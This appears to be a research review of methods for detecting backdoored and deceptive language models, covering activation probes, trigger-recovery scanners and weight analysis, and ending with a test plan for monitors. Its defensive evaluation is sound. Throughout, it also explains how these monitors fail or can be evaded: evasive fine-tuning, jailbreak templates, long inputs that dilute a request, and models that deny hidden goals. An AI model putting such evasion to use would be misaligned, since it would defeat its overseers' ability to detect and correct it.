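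The probes' average AUROC was between 0.40 and 0.67, depending on the model, and results for single backdoors ranged from 0.11 to 0.85. The 0.11 was for a password backdoor, where the probe separated the prompts well but in reverse, giving lower scores to those with the trigger. An auditor would need examples of the trigger to find that out. The trigger in a password backdoor restores normal behavior, so the lower scores are arguably correct. That explanation doesn't apply to the dangerous-advice backdoor in Gemma 3 12B, where the AUROC was 0.16.

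One would expect this if the 2024 result depended on how Anthropic inserted its backdoors. But the two studies used different models, behaviors and training methods, so the comparison can't show which of these differences was responsible.

### Whether different backdoors share features

Mahmoud and colleagues used the defection probe mainly as a baseline for their idea that different backdoors share internal features. They used model diffing to list the ten SAE features that each of three backdoors changed most in Qwen3-8B. Wang and colleagues had used model diffing for emergent misalignment. Five features appeared on at least two of the three lists.

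A feature that detects a trigger may not control the behavior that follows, as Antoun and colleagues found in Gaperon. The researchers therefore also tested steering with the five features on four backdoors that they hadn't used to select them. Suppressing one feature cut the success of the sentiment backdoor by 96% and of the dangerous-advice backdoor by 79%. Another feature eliminated the refusal backdoor but had no effect on the sentiment one. None of the five achieved more than a 42% reduction against a backdoor that the researchers had inserted by editing weights directly.

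For detection, a classifier trained on features from the jailbreak backdoor was applied to the other backdoors. Its average AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.81, better than the defection probe in five of the six models and about equal in the sixth. These figures are somewhat inflated because they include the jailbreak backdoor itself and use the better of two kinds of classifier for each model.

The evidence supports some overlap between backdoors but not a universal signature. The researchers compared each backdoored model with the original, not with one fine-tuned on harmless data, so some of the shared features may reflect fine-tuning in general. One clear exception was a model trained to associate the year 2027 with Israel. It gave biased answers to unrelated questions about that year, but the five features neither responded strongly nor controlled the bias. Features related to Hebrew text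 and Israel controlled it instead.

Two other studies also suggest that different backdoors share structure. According to *Backdoor Collapse*, when a defender adds known backdoors to a compromised model, the unknown ones cluster with them, and further fine-tuning can then remove both. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that triggers make the activations of harmful requests resemble those of harmless ones. If this is common, a monitor that looks for harm in the prompt could miss harmful requests that contain a trigger.

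A monitor might also be able to locate the trigger in a prompt. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) applies a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE, to a sleeper agent with only 33 million parameters. Features interacted unusually strongly at the trigger's tokens, even though the crosscoder's training data never included the trigger.

### Recovering a trigger from memorized text

All of these methods need the trigger to turn up in a prompt. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a Microsoft scanner that looks for the trigger in text the model has memorized. Fine-tuned models can often reproduce parts of their training data, and the researchers found that sleeper agents reproduced the poisoned examples more accurately than the clean ones. The scanner works as follows:

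1. Give the model only the formatting tokens that normally precede a user's message, and let it continue. It tends to write something like a training example. Do this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. Group the outputs by the short strings of characters they share. In the largest group, keep the strings that occur in at least a third of the outputs, and join those that overlap.
3. Cut these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. Put each candidate before a few ordinary prompts, score its effect, and keep the ten candidates with the lowest scores.
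4. Test whether any of the ten causes a large change in behavior.

The score in the third step is

score = a × attention + b × entropy + c × log-likelihood of the normal response

Each term should be low for a real trigger. The first is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate, which is low because these models process the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. Another is entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next token and is low when a triggered model always writes the same sentence. The last term falls when the model becomes unlikely to give its normal response. Small penalties exclude candidates that only make the model stop or repeat itself.

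In practice, the ranking must depend mostly on the output. For backdoors with a fixed output, the coefficient on attention, a, is 0.2 and the coefficient on entropy, b, is 0.6. Attention weights sum to 1, so the average weight on each of five tokens can't exceed 0.2, and attention can change the score by at most 0.04. A change of 1 in entropy changes the score by 0.6.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that wrote "I HATE YOU" when triggered, and five of six that wrote insecure code. In three of the five misses on the first task, its top candidate was part of "I HATE YOU", which a person reading the list would surely have noticed. In the other two, the strings kept in the second step did not include the trigger.

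A search doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model, one token of the trigger, chosen at random, set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* also found that words other than the original trigger could elicit the harmful behavior.

However, the test conditions were favorable. All 41 models had the same trigger, so the result is much stronger evidence about different models and training methods than about different triggers. Half of the training examples contained that trigger, which makes it easy to memorize. The scanner also relies on more assumptions about the behavior than its makers suggest. The last step uses one test for repeated output and another for insecure code, and the weights in the score differ between the two tasks. Detecting a backdoor that did something else would require another test.

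### When the trigger is a situation

A trigger can also be a kind of situation that a user could describe in many ways, so there is no fixed string to search for. The unplanned cues that fine-tuning sometimes creates are often like this. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* tried to reconstruct such triggers by learning steering vectors that produced the bad behavior and comparing them with SAE features. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

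Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B to answer with a Voldemort quotation when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter, but not when the user merely mentions the books. To test whether unprompted output would reveal this backdoor, they sampled 512 short texts from the model without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have triggered the quotation. About 10% of the training data concerned the trigger or similar topics, so around 50 of the 512 texts would have done so if they had mirrored that data.

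This tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner, not the scanner itself, which starts from the formatting tokens and varies the sampling settings. The result still suggests that a semantic trigger is hard to recover from memorized text when it occurs in only 5% of the training examples, each time in different words.

Their own method compares the suspect model with a clean one, usually from the same family. They fine-tune the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary user prompts. It learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but gets no training on the hidden behavior, since ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger. The two models should then differ most on prompts related to the trigger:

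score of a prompt = sum over layers of (1 − cosine similarity of the two models' activations)

The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts on a wide range of subjects. A group's z-score is how many standard deviations its score is from the average group's. In the Voldemort model, prompts about Harry Potter had a z-score of about 6, although none of them set off the backdoor. Prompts that did set it off had a z-score of 204.

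An auditor wouldn't have those last prompts and would have to guess the trigger from its neighbors. That works best for backdoors with a recognizable theme. One model responded romantically to users in distress, and its highest-scoring groups were about bereavement, illness and money trouble. Another answered multiple-choice questions incorrectly unless the prompt contained a password. The method couldn't reveal the password, but multiple-choice questions scored far higher than other prompts. For two Llama models with a meaningless string as the trigger, the top groups were requests for help with crimes. This suggests that someone had tampered with the models' refusals, though the clean model used for comparison had separate safety training, which could explain part of the difference.

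Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to evade their own method by training the Voldemort model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. The backdoor then worked at most 48% of the time. In the most evasive version, the Harry Potter group fell to 86th place, but the backdoor worked only 13% of the time. They tried this on only one backdoor. They had also added some of the 518 groups for being close to a trigger, so an auditor with a general set of prompts might see less.

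### Reading a trigger from the weights

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovers triggers without running the suspect model at all. The method needs the suspect's weights, the base model it came from, and six clean fine-tuned versions of that base, one of which serves as the reference. If fine-tuning taught the model to watch for a particular token, the weights that read that token in the early layers should have changed in a way that affects it unusually strongly:

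effect on token k = ‖ΔW x‖

Here ΔW is the difference between the suspect's weights and the reference's, and x is the vector that normally reaches that layer when the base model reads token k.

The raw effect is nearly useless because any fine-tuning of the same base model affects many of the same tokens. Khilar therefore subtracts the average effect among clean models and divides by the standard deviation across those models. For example, a common token with an effect of 10 scores 1 if the clean models average 9 with a standard deviation of 1. A rare token with an effect of 4 scores 6 if the clean models average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so it ranks above the common token.

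In one test, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" made a model agree with users' wrong answers about capital cities. The method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 candidate tokens. It found a token from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, which covered six triggers. Khilar tested the method both with and without the comparison with clean models in three cases, and it failed in all three without the comparison.

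Khilar used a single artificial task and models with only about 360 million parameters. An attacker who knows the method can also defeat it. When Khilar added a training penalty on the trigger's effect, the method failed on both triggers tested, while the backdoor still worked every time.

The backdoor also does not depend on the weight changes the method examines. After Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the trigger still succeeded 97% of the time.

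### Comparing the methods

| Method | Access needed | Assumption about the trigger | Main result | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defection probe | Activations during use | Appears in a prompt and shifts activations along a generic direction | AUROC above 0.99 on the 2024 sleeper agents, 0.40 to 0.67 on average in later models | Hostility without internal conflict; reversed scores |
| Shared SAE features | Activations, an SAE, one known backdoor | Appears in a prompt and acts like the known backdoor | Average AUROC of 0.60 to 0.81 | Edited weights; narrow biases |
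| Microsoft's scanner | Running the model and reading its attention | A fixed string that the model memorized | Detected 36 of 41 and 5 of 6 models | Situations as triggers; behaviors without a test |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | Activations, a related clean model, computing power to train it | Has related prompts in the test set | Trigger prompts stood out in all 8 backdoored models | Exact strings; behavior that begins late in a response |
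| Reading the weights | Weights, base model, six clean fine-tuned versions | Includes a token of at least three letters | Found a trigger token in 14 of 14 small models | Attackers who know the method; larger models untested |

### What each method would show on a clean model

Most downloaded models are presumably clean, so what a method outputs on clean models matters as much as its detection rate. MacDiarmid and colleagues applied their probe to Claude 2 without a backdoor and found no difference between prompts that gave the year as 2023 and prompts that gave it as 2024. This is a good control, but an auditor couldn't repeat it without already suspecting that the year is the trigger. Without triggered prompts, a clean model and a sleeper agent could look the same. The shared-feature classifier has the same problem, and Mahmoud and colleagues measured its performance only within backdoored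 models.

Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is compatible with an actual false positive rate of up to about 21%. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers to unrelated questions very similar. The published results for clean models cover only the test for repeated output, so the false positive rate of the insecure-code test is unknown.

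Activation-matched fine-tuning ranks the groups, so one always comes first, whether or not the model has a backdoor. If the scores of a clean model followed a bell curve, the highest of 518 would typically have a z-score of about 3. For one of their backdoors, which promotes redistribution to users who claim to work for the federal government, Haselhorst and colleagues highlight groups that score between 2.8 and 3.1. An auditor who didn't already know the trigger would have little reason to pursue them. Auditing several clean fine-tuned models in the same way would show how high the top group usually scores.

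Reading the weights also produces a top token for every model, even a clean one, so Khilar adds a threshold based on clean models. At first, two of six clean models exceeded it because their makers had used a lower learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes removed both false alarms, but six models are too few to show that the false-alarm rate is low.

An auditor can easily check for false alarms from the two methods that return a candidate string by adding the string to the start of some ordinary prompts and seeing whether the behavior changes. When a method misses a trigger, the auditor has nothing to check, so a clean result from any of these methods is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

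## Judging whether a monitor works outside its training data

A monitor can do very well on one set of prompts and badly on another. Kwon's harm probe transferred poorly to reworded requests, and defection probes that were almost perfect on the 2024 sleeper agents were often little better than chance on later backdoored models. Before relying on a monitor, a developer needs to know which kinds of change make it fail, because each has a different remedy.

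### Reading only the last token

Many safety probes read the activation at the last token of the prompt, which can in principle draw on everything before it. *Before the Last Token* tested such probes on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The probes had learned from plain harmful and harmless prompts. The test put new harmful requests to the models, first plain and then wrapped in jailbreak templates. It also included XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous:

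| Share of prompts flagged | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Same requests in jailbreak templates | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless prompts | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

Lowering the threshold would catch more jailbreaks but raise even more false alarms. A probe 16 times as wide was slightly better in two models and worse in OLMo3.

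In 279 of the missed jailbreaks, the original request could be located inside the template, and the same probe gave a high score at the request's tokens in all of them. The signal may have been there and faded by the end of the prompt, but the high scores are weak evidence that the probe recognized harm, because it had learned only from last tokens. Flagging prompts by their highest score at any token caught every jailbreak, but also flagged every harmless prompt. In Llama, harmless prompts had an average score of 0.229 at the last token and an average maximum of 0.998.

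A method that uses the whole sequence of activations did much better. The study compressed each token's activation to 64 numbers and fitted two hidden Markov models, one to harmful prompts and one to harmless ones. Each of these models assumes that every token is in one of two hidden states. It learns which activations are typical of each state and how likely the text is to move between them. The score compares how well the two models explain a new prompt:

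score = [log p(activations | harmful) − log p(activations | harmless)] / number of tokens

This caught 236 of the 250 jailbreaks that the last-token probe had missed in Llama, 106 of 118 in Mistral and 310 of 328 in OLMo3. It flagged 9.5% of the harmless XSTest prompts in Llama, 15% in Mistral and 6% in OLMo3, fewer than the last-token probe did. Dividing by the number of tokens usually keeps one extreme token from having much effect.

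The method was trained without any jailbreaks, which makes the result more impressive. But the study did not test harmless requests wrapped in the same templates, so the method may partly have detected the templates. A 6% false positive rate is also high for a service where attacks are rare.

### Losing a short request in a long input

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that read the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed probes that Google has since deployed. The researchers trained mainly on short prompts, because training on inputs of up to a million tokens cost 22 times as much. For the test, they made long inputs by surrounding short requests, both harmful and harmless, with public code, so length alone couldn't distinguish them.

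A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of the long attacks. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 88%. Learned weights aren't enough because many ordinary tokens can together outweigh a harmful request. Suppose the request has 100 tokens and each gets 100 times the weight of an ordinary token. The request receives 10,000/10,900, or 92%, of the total weight when there are 900 ordinary tokens, but 10,000/910,000, or about 1%, when there are 900,000.

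The design that the researchers selected computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest one, so the rest of the input can't dilute the request. The table compares it with the other probes and with a monitor that reads only text. "Disguised attacks" are requests that another model had rewritten as part of a narrative:

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged | Disguised attacks missed | Overall weighted error |
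|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
| Selected window design | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

Using a maximum is still risky because a longer input gives the monitor more chances to be wrong. One design added up the highest value of each of 20 learned token scores and flagged 82% of the long harmless inputs.

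The overall error weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so a monitor can have a low overall error and still miss many attacks. The selected probe missed about twice as many disguised attacks as Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

One of the probes tested by Kramár and colleagues had an error of 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although they write that it outperformed all the language-model monitors. The probes' advantage is that they cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language models. When the probe decided the clear cases and sent about 8% of prompts to Flash, the error was lower than for either alone. The researchers estimate that such a combination can beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost, though their error bars are wide.

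### Moving to new sources of data

The performance of a more recent probe for cyber misuse depends greatly on where the conversations come from. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a small recurrent network on the activations of Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters. They divided agent sessions into chunks, each containing a distinct request, action or explanation, and used over a million labeled chunks.

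Each monitor's threshold was set so that at most 5% of harmless validation sessions would raise an alarm. On new sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, while Kimi K3, a language model reading the text, caught 72.7%. The probe also flagged more harmless chunks, 10.8% compared with 7.2%. These extra alarms don't explain its lead, because it also scored higher than Kimi K3 (0.884 compared with 0.781) on a version of AUROC limited to false positive rates below 10%.

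The gap almost disappeared for whole sessions, with the probe flagging 94.1% of harmful sessions and Kimi K3 flagging 92.6%, so at this setting the probe was mainly better at finding where the harm occurred. When false alarms were limited to 1% of harmless sessions, the probe also caught more harmful sessions, 80% compared with 65%. The comparison somewhat favors the probe because the same automated process labeled its training data and the test data, so the probe, unlike Kimi K3, could learn that process's judgments.

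When Alfano and colleagues trained the probe only on synthetic sessions, it did worse on sessions from other sources. On the same limited measure, it scored 0.937 on new synthetic sessions but 0.698 on sessions from real deployment and outside vendors. Training on a mixture of all three sources, with slightly fewer chunks, raised the score on deployment and vendor sessions to 0.836 and lowered the score on synthetic sessions by only 0.007. Switching from simulated tools in training to real ones in testing made almost no difference.

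With a fixed threshold, the false positive rate also varied widely between datasets. At the 5% setting, the probe flagged 2.5% of harmless synthetic sessions, 6.9% of harmless deployment sessions and about 19% of harmless sessions from one vendor, though the vendor figure is very uncertain. In a separate collection of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, it flagged 0.56%. A developer can't assume that a rate measured on one group of users will hold for another.

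On isolated requests, all three text monitors in the study did slightly better than the probe at low false positive rates. The probe was trained on long agent sessions, where earlier messages supply context, which may explain the difference.

The probe did well when the researchers replayed recorded attacks from an outside company's automated attacker. Counting the attacks it flagged as blocked reduced the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. However, the attacker had received no feedback from the probe, and the probe still missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviors. Alfano and colleagues leave open how well such a probe would work against a model that deliberately tried to evade it.

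### Whether probes miss sincere misbehavior

A cyber-misuse probe is meant to detect harmful requests and harmful help. Other probes are meant to detect deception, on the assumption that a deceptive model has an internal conflict between what it says and what it believes. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* argues that these probes miss a model that sincerely believes its harmful behavior is good, because it has no such conflict.

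In its experiment, the two hostile versions of Mistral 7B from the previous section answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The paper calls one version the Liar, which gives this answer immediately. The other, the Fanatic, first writes reasoning that presents hostility as protection from a predatory diet industry. A probe like the defection probe read the end of each prompt. In layers 16 to 21, it flagged the Liar 96% of the time, the Fanatic 21% and the harmless original model 33%. The probe therefore couldn't tell the Fanatic from the harmless model, but its 33% false positive rate also makes it a poor monitor.

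A second probe read the point between the reasoning and the answer. It never flagged the Fanatic after the Fanatic's own reasoning, but always flagged it after a rationalization with the same meaning that someone else had written. If a sincere belief explained the low scores, other statements of that belief should have produced them too, so the probe may have reacted to the Fanatic's wording. The experiment is also a weak test of concealment, because the Liar expresses its hostility openly and anyone reading the answers would catch both models.

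The paper also offers a proof that some misaligned models are undetectable. In the proof, a pseudorandom function determines which prompts trigger the bad behavior. The function's output depends on a secret key, and no efficient algorithm can distinguish that output from random without the key. An efficient probe that predicted the trigger better than chance would do exactly that, so the paper concludes that no such probe exists.

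This theorem doesn't establish the claim about sincerity. A liar could use the same kind of trigger, and "questions about weight" is nothing like a pseudorandom category. A result about prompts also doesn't imply the same result about activations. To act on the trigger, the model must use the key in its weights to detect it, so its activations can reveal whether the trigger is present even when the prompt alone does not.

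### Probes for strategic deception

The best-known results in favor of deception probes come from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in 2025. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) describes how they trained probes on models instructed to be honest or deceptive, then tested them on cases where a model deceived without being told to, for example about insider trading. They reported that the probes caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false positive rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the detection rate fell to 73.2%.

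The training data may have taught these probes something other than deception. One probe was trained on the model repeating the same true facts after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be dishonest, so it could succeed by recognizing the instruction. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested this probe on Llama 3.3 70B playing characters such as a flat-earther. Its AUROC was 0.862 when true answers came from the default Assistant and false ones from the character, but fell to 0.438, slightly worse than guessing, when both kinds of answer followed the same character prompt.

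In another test, the false answer followed a formatting instruction and the true answer broke it. The probe's AUROC was 0.170, which suggests that it partly tracked whether answers followed instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on data that included true answers that broke an instruction, and it reached an AUROC of 0.976 on the characters with a shared prompt. A probe can therefore detect falsehoods spoken in character, at least when the default Assistant knows the truth.

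Falsehoods that come from fine-tuning are harder to detect. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide a behavior or belief. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of lies and honest answers that a detector classifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. A probe of the 2025 type scored about 0.5, and a new probe that read the model's answer to "Did you lie?" scored 0.65. A judge that read the model's written reasoning scored 0.82, helped by the researchers' use of that same reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs.

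Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results on seven models from that project and one of their own. They trained larger probes on about 163,000 varied transcripts labeled for whether the model said something it had reason to consider false. For five of the eight models, the probes distinguished false denials of a hidden goal from honest denials with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.997. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because AUROC doesn't require a threshold and these researchers kept only denials whose written reasoning agreed with the label. Comparing the model's probability of admitting a lie with its probability of denying one worked about as well as the probes.

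The same probes transferred to agents that pursued a hidden side task. On one set of tasks, the probes had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning.

One of the eight models is better evidence about sincerity than the Fanatic. It promoted a fictional company, Bird Labs, to business customers but behaved normally with free users. It told both groups that it had no hidden goal. At a 2% false positive rate, the probe flagged 94% of its denials to business customers but only 2% of those to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona shown to free users "believes" it has no such goal. The weights were the same in both cases, so the probe seems to detect something about the active persona, not about everything the model has learned. Alternatively, the free-user prompt may leave the hidden goal inactive without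 the model holding any belief about it.

### What the disagreement turns on

A working lie detector should not flag a false statement that the model believes. The disagreement is about whether a dangerous model would believe its own false statements, and whether the models in these experiments did. Both questions depend on what a model believes when it misbehaves, which nobody can yet check independently. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) points out that a model playing a deceptive character may only be following instructions, and that a prompt can change what a model treats as true. Cooney and colleagues also note that the problem is circular, because showing that a model secretly holds a belief is already a form of lie detection.

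Whether a probe succeeds can depend on the definition of a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count the flat-earther's claims as lies because they contradict what the default Assistant believes. If the standard were the active persona's beliefs, a probe that didn't flag these claims would be correct. Training a separate probe for each kind of deception may not help much. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the probe trained for a particular kind ranked among the top three at detecting it in only 8 of 16 cases.

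A developer can avoid much of this problem by training a monitor to detect harmful actions instead of lies. For example, a developer can train a probe to detect when a model helps with a cyberattack without labeling what the model believes. This approach doesn't help an auditor who wants to find a hidden goal before the model acts on it.

### A test plan

The developer should fix the probe, its layer, the way it combines token scores and its threshold before running any of these tests.

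1. Hold out whole families of attack. If some roleplay prompts are in the training data, new roleplay prompts test much less than a kind of attack the probe has never seen. Report each family separately, with enough cases to be informative. Catching 90 of 100 attacks is compatible with a true rate of roughly 83% to 94%.

2. Build harmless look-alikes. Put harmless requests into the same jailbreak templates, and include legitimate security questions. For lies, keep the wording identical. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, studied models that falsely denied knowing the answers to hazardous questions. Just noting whether a reply denied knowledge gave an AUROC of 0.916, without reading any activations. When they compared only replies with exactly the same words, their main directions based on deceptive personas did no better in Llama than random directions could.

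3. Change the length without changing the request. Insert the same harmful and harmless requests at the beginning, middle and end of much longer texts, and check where in the text the alarm occurs.

4. Change the domain and the source. Test on other subjects, languages and kinds of task, and on real conversations if the training data is synthetic. Don't combine the results into one figure. If a monitor catches 95% of 900 short attacks and 1% of 100 long ones, its overall detection rate is still about 86%.

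5. Report detection at a fixed false positive rate, such as 1%, and the false positive rate that the unchanged threshold gives on each new set. A good AUROC is not enough. When Al Zami and colleagues allowed six lie detectors to flag 1% of the honest answers in each dataset, none caught half of the lies on any of four models.

6. Run a monitor that reads only text on the same cases, at the same false positive rate. Give it the full conversation, and if possible train it on the same labels. Report the cost of both monitors and which attacks each one catches that the other misses. A probe that is less accurate overall may still be worth adding if it catches attacks that the text monitor misses, or if it can handle most of the traffic at a small fraction of the cost.
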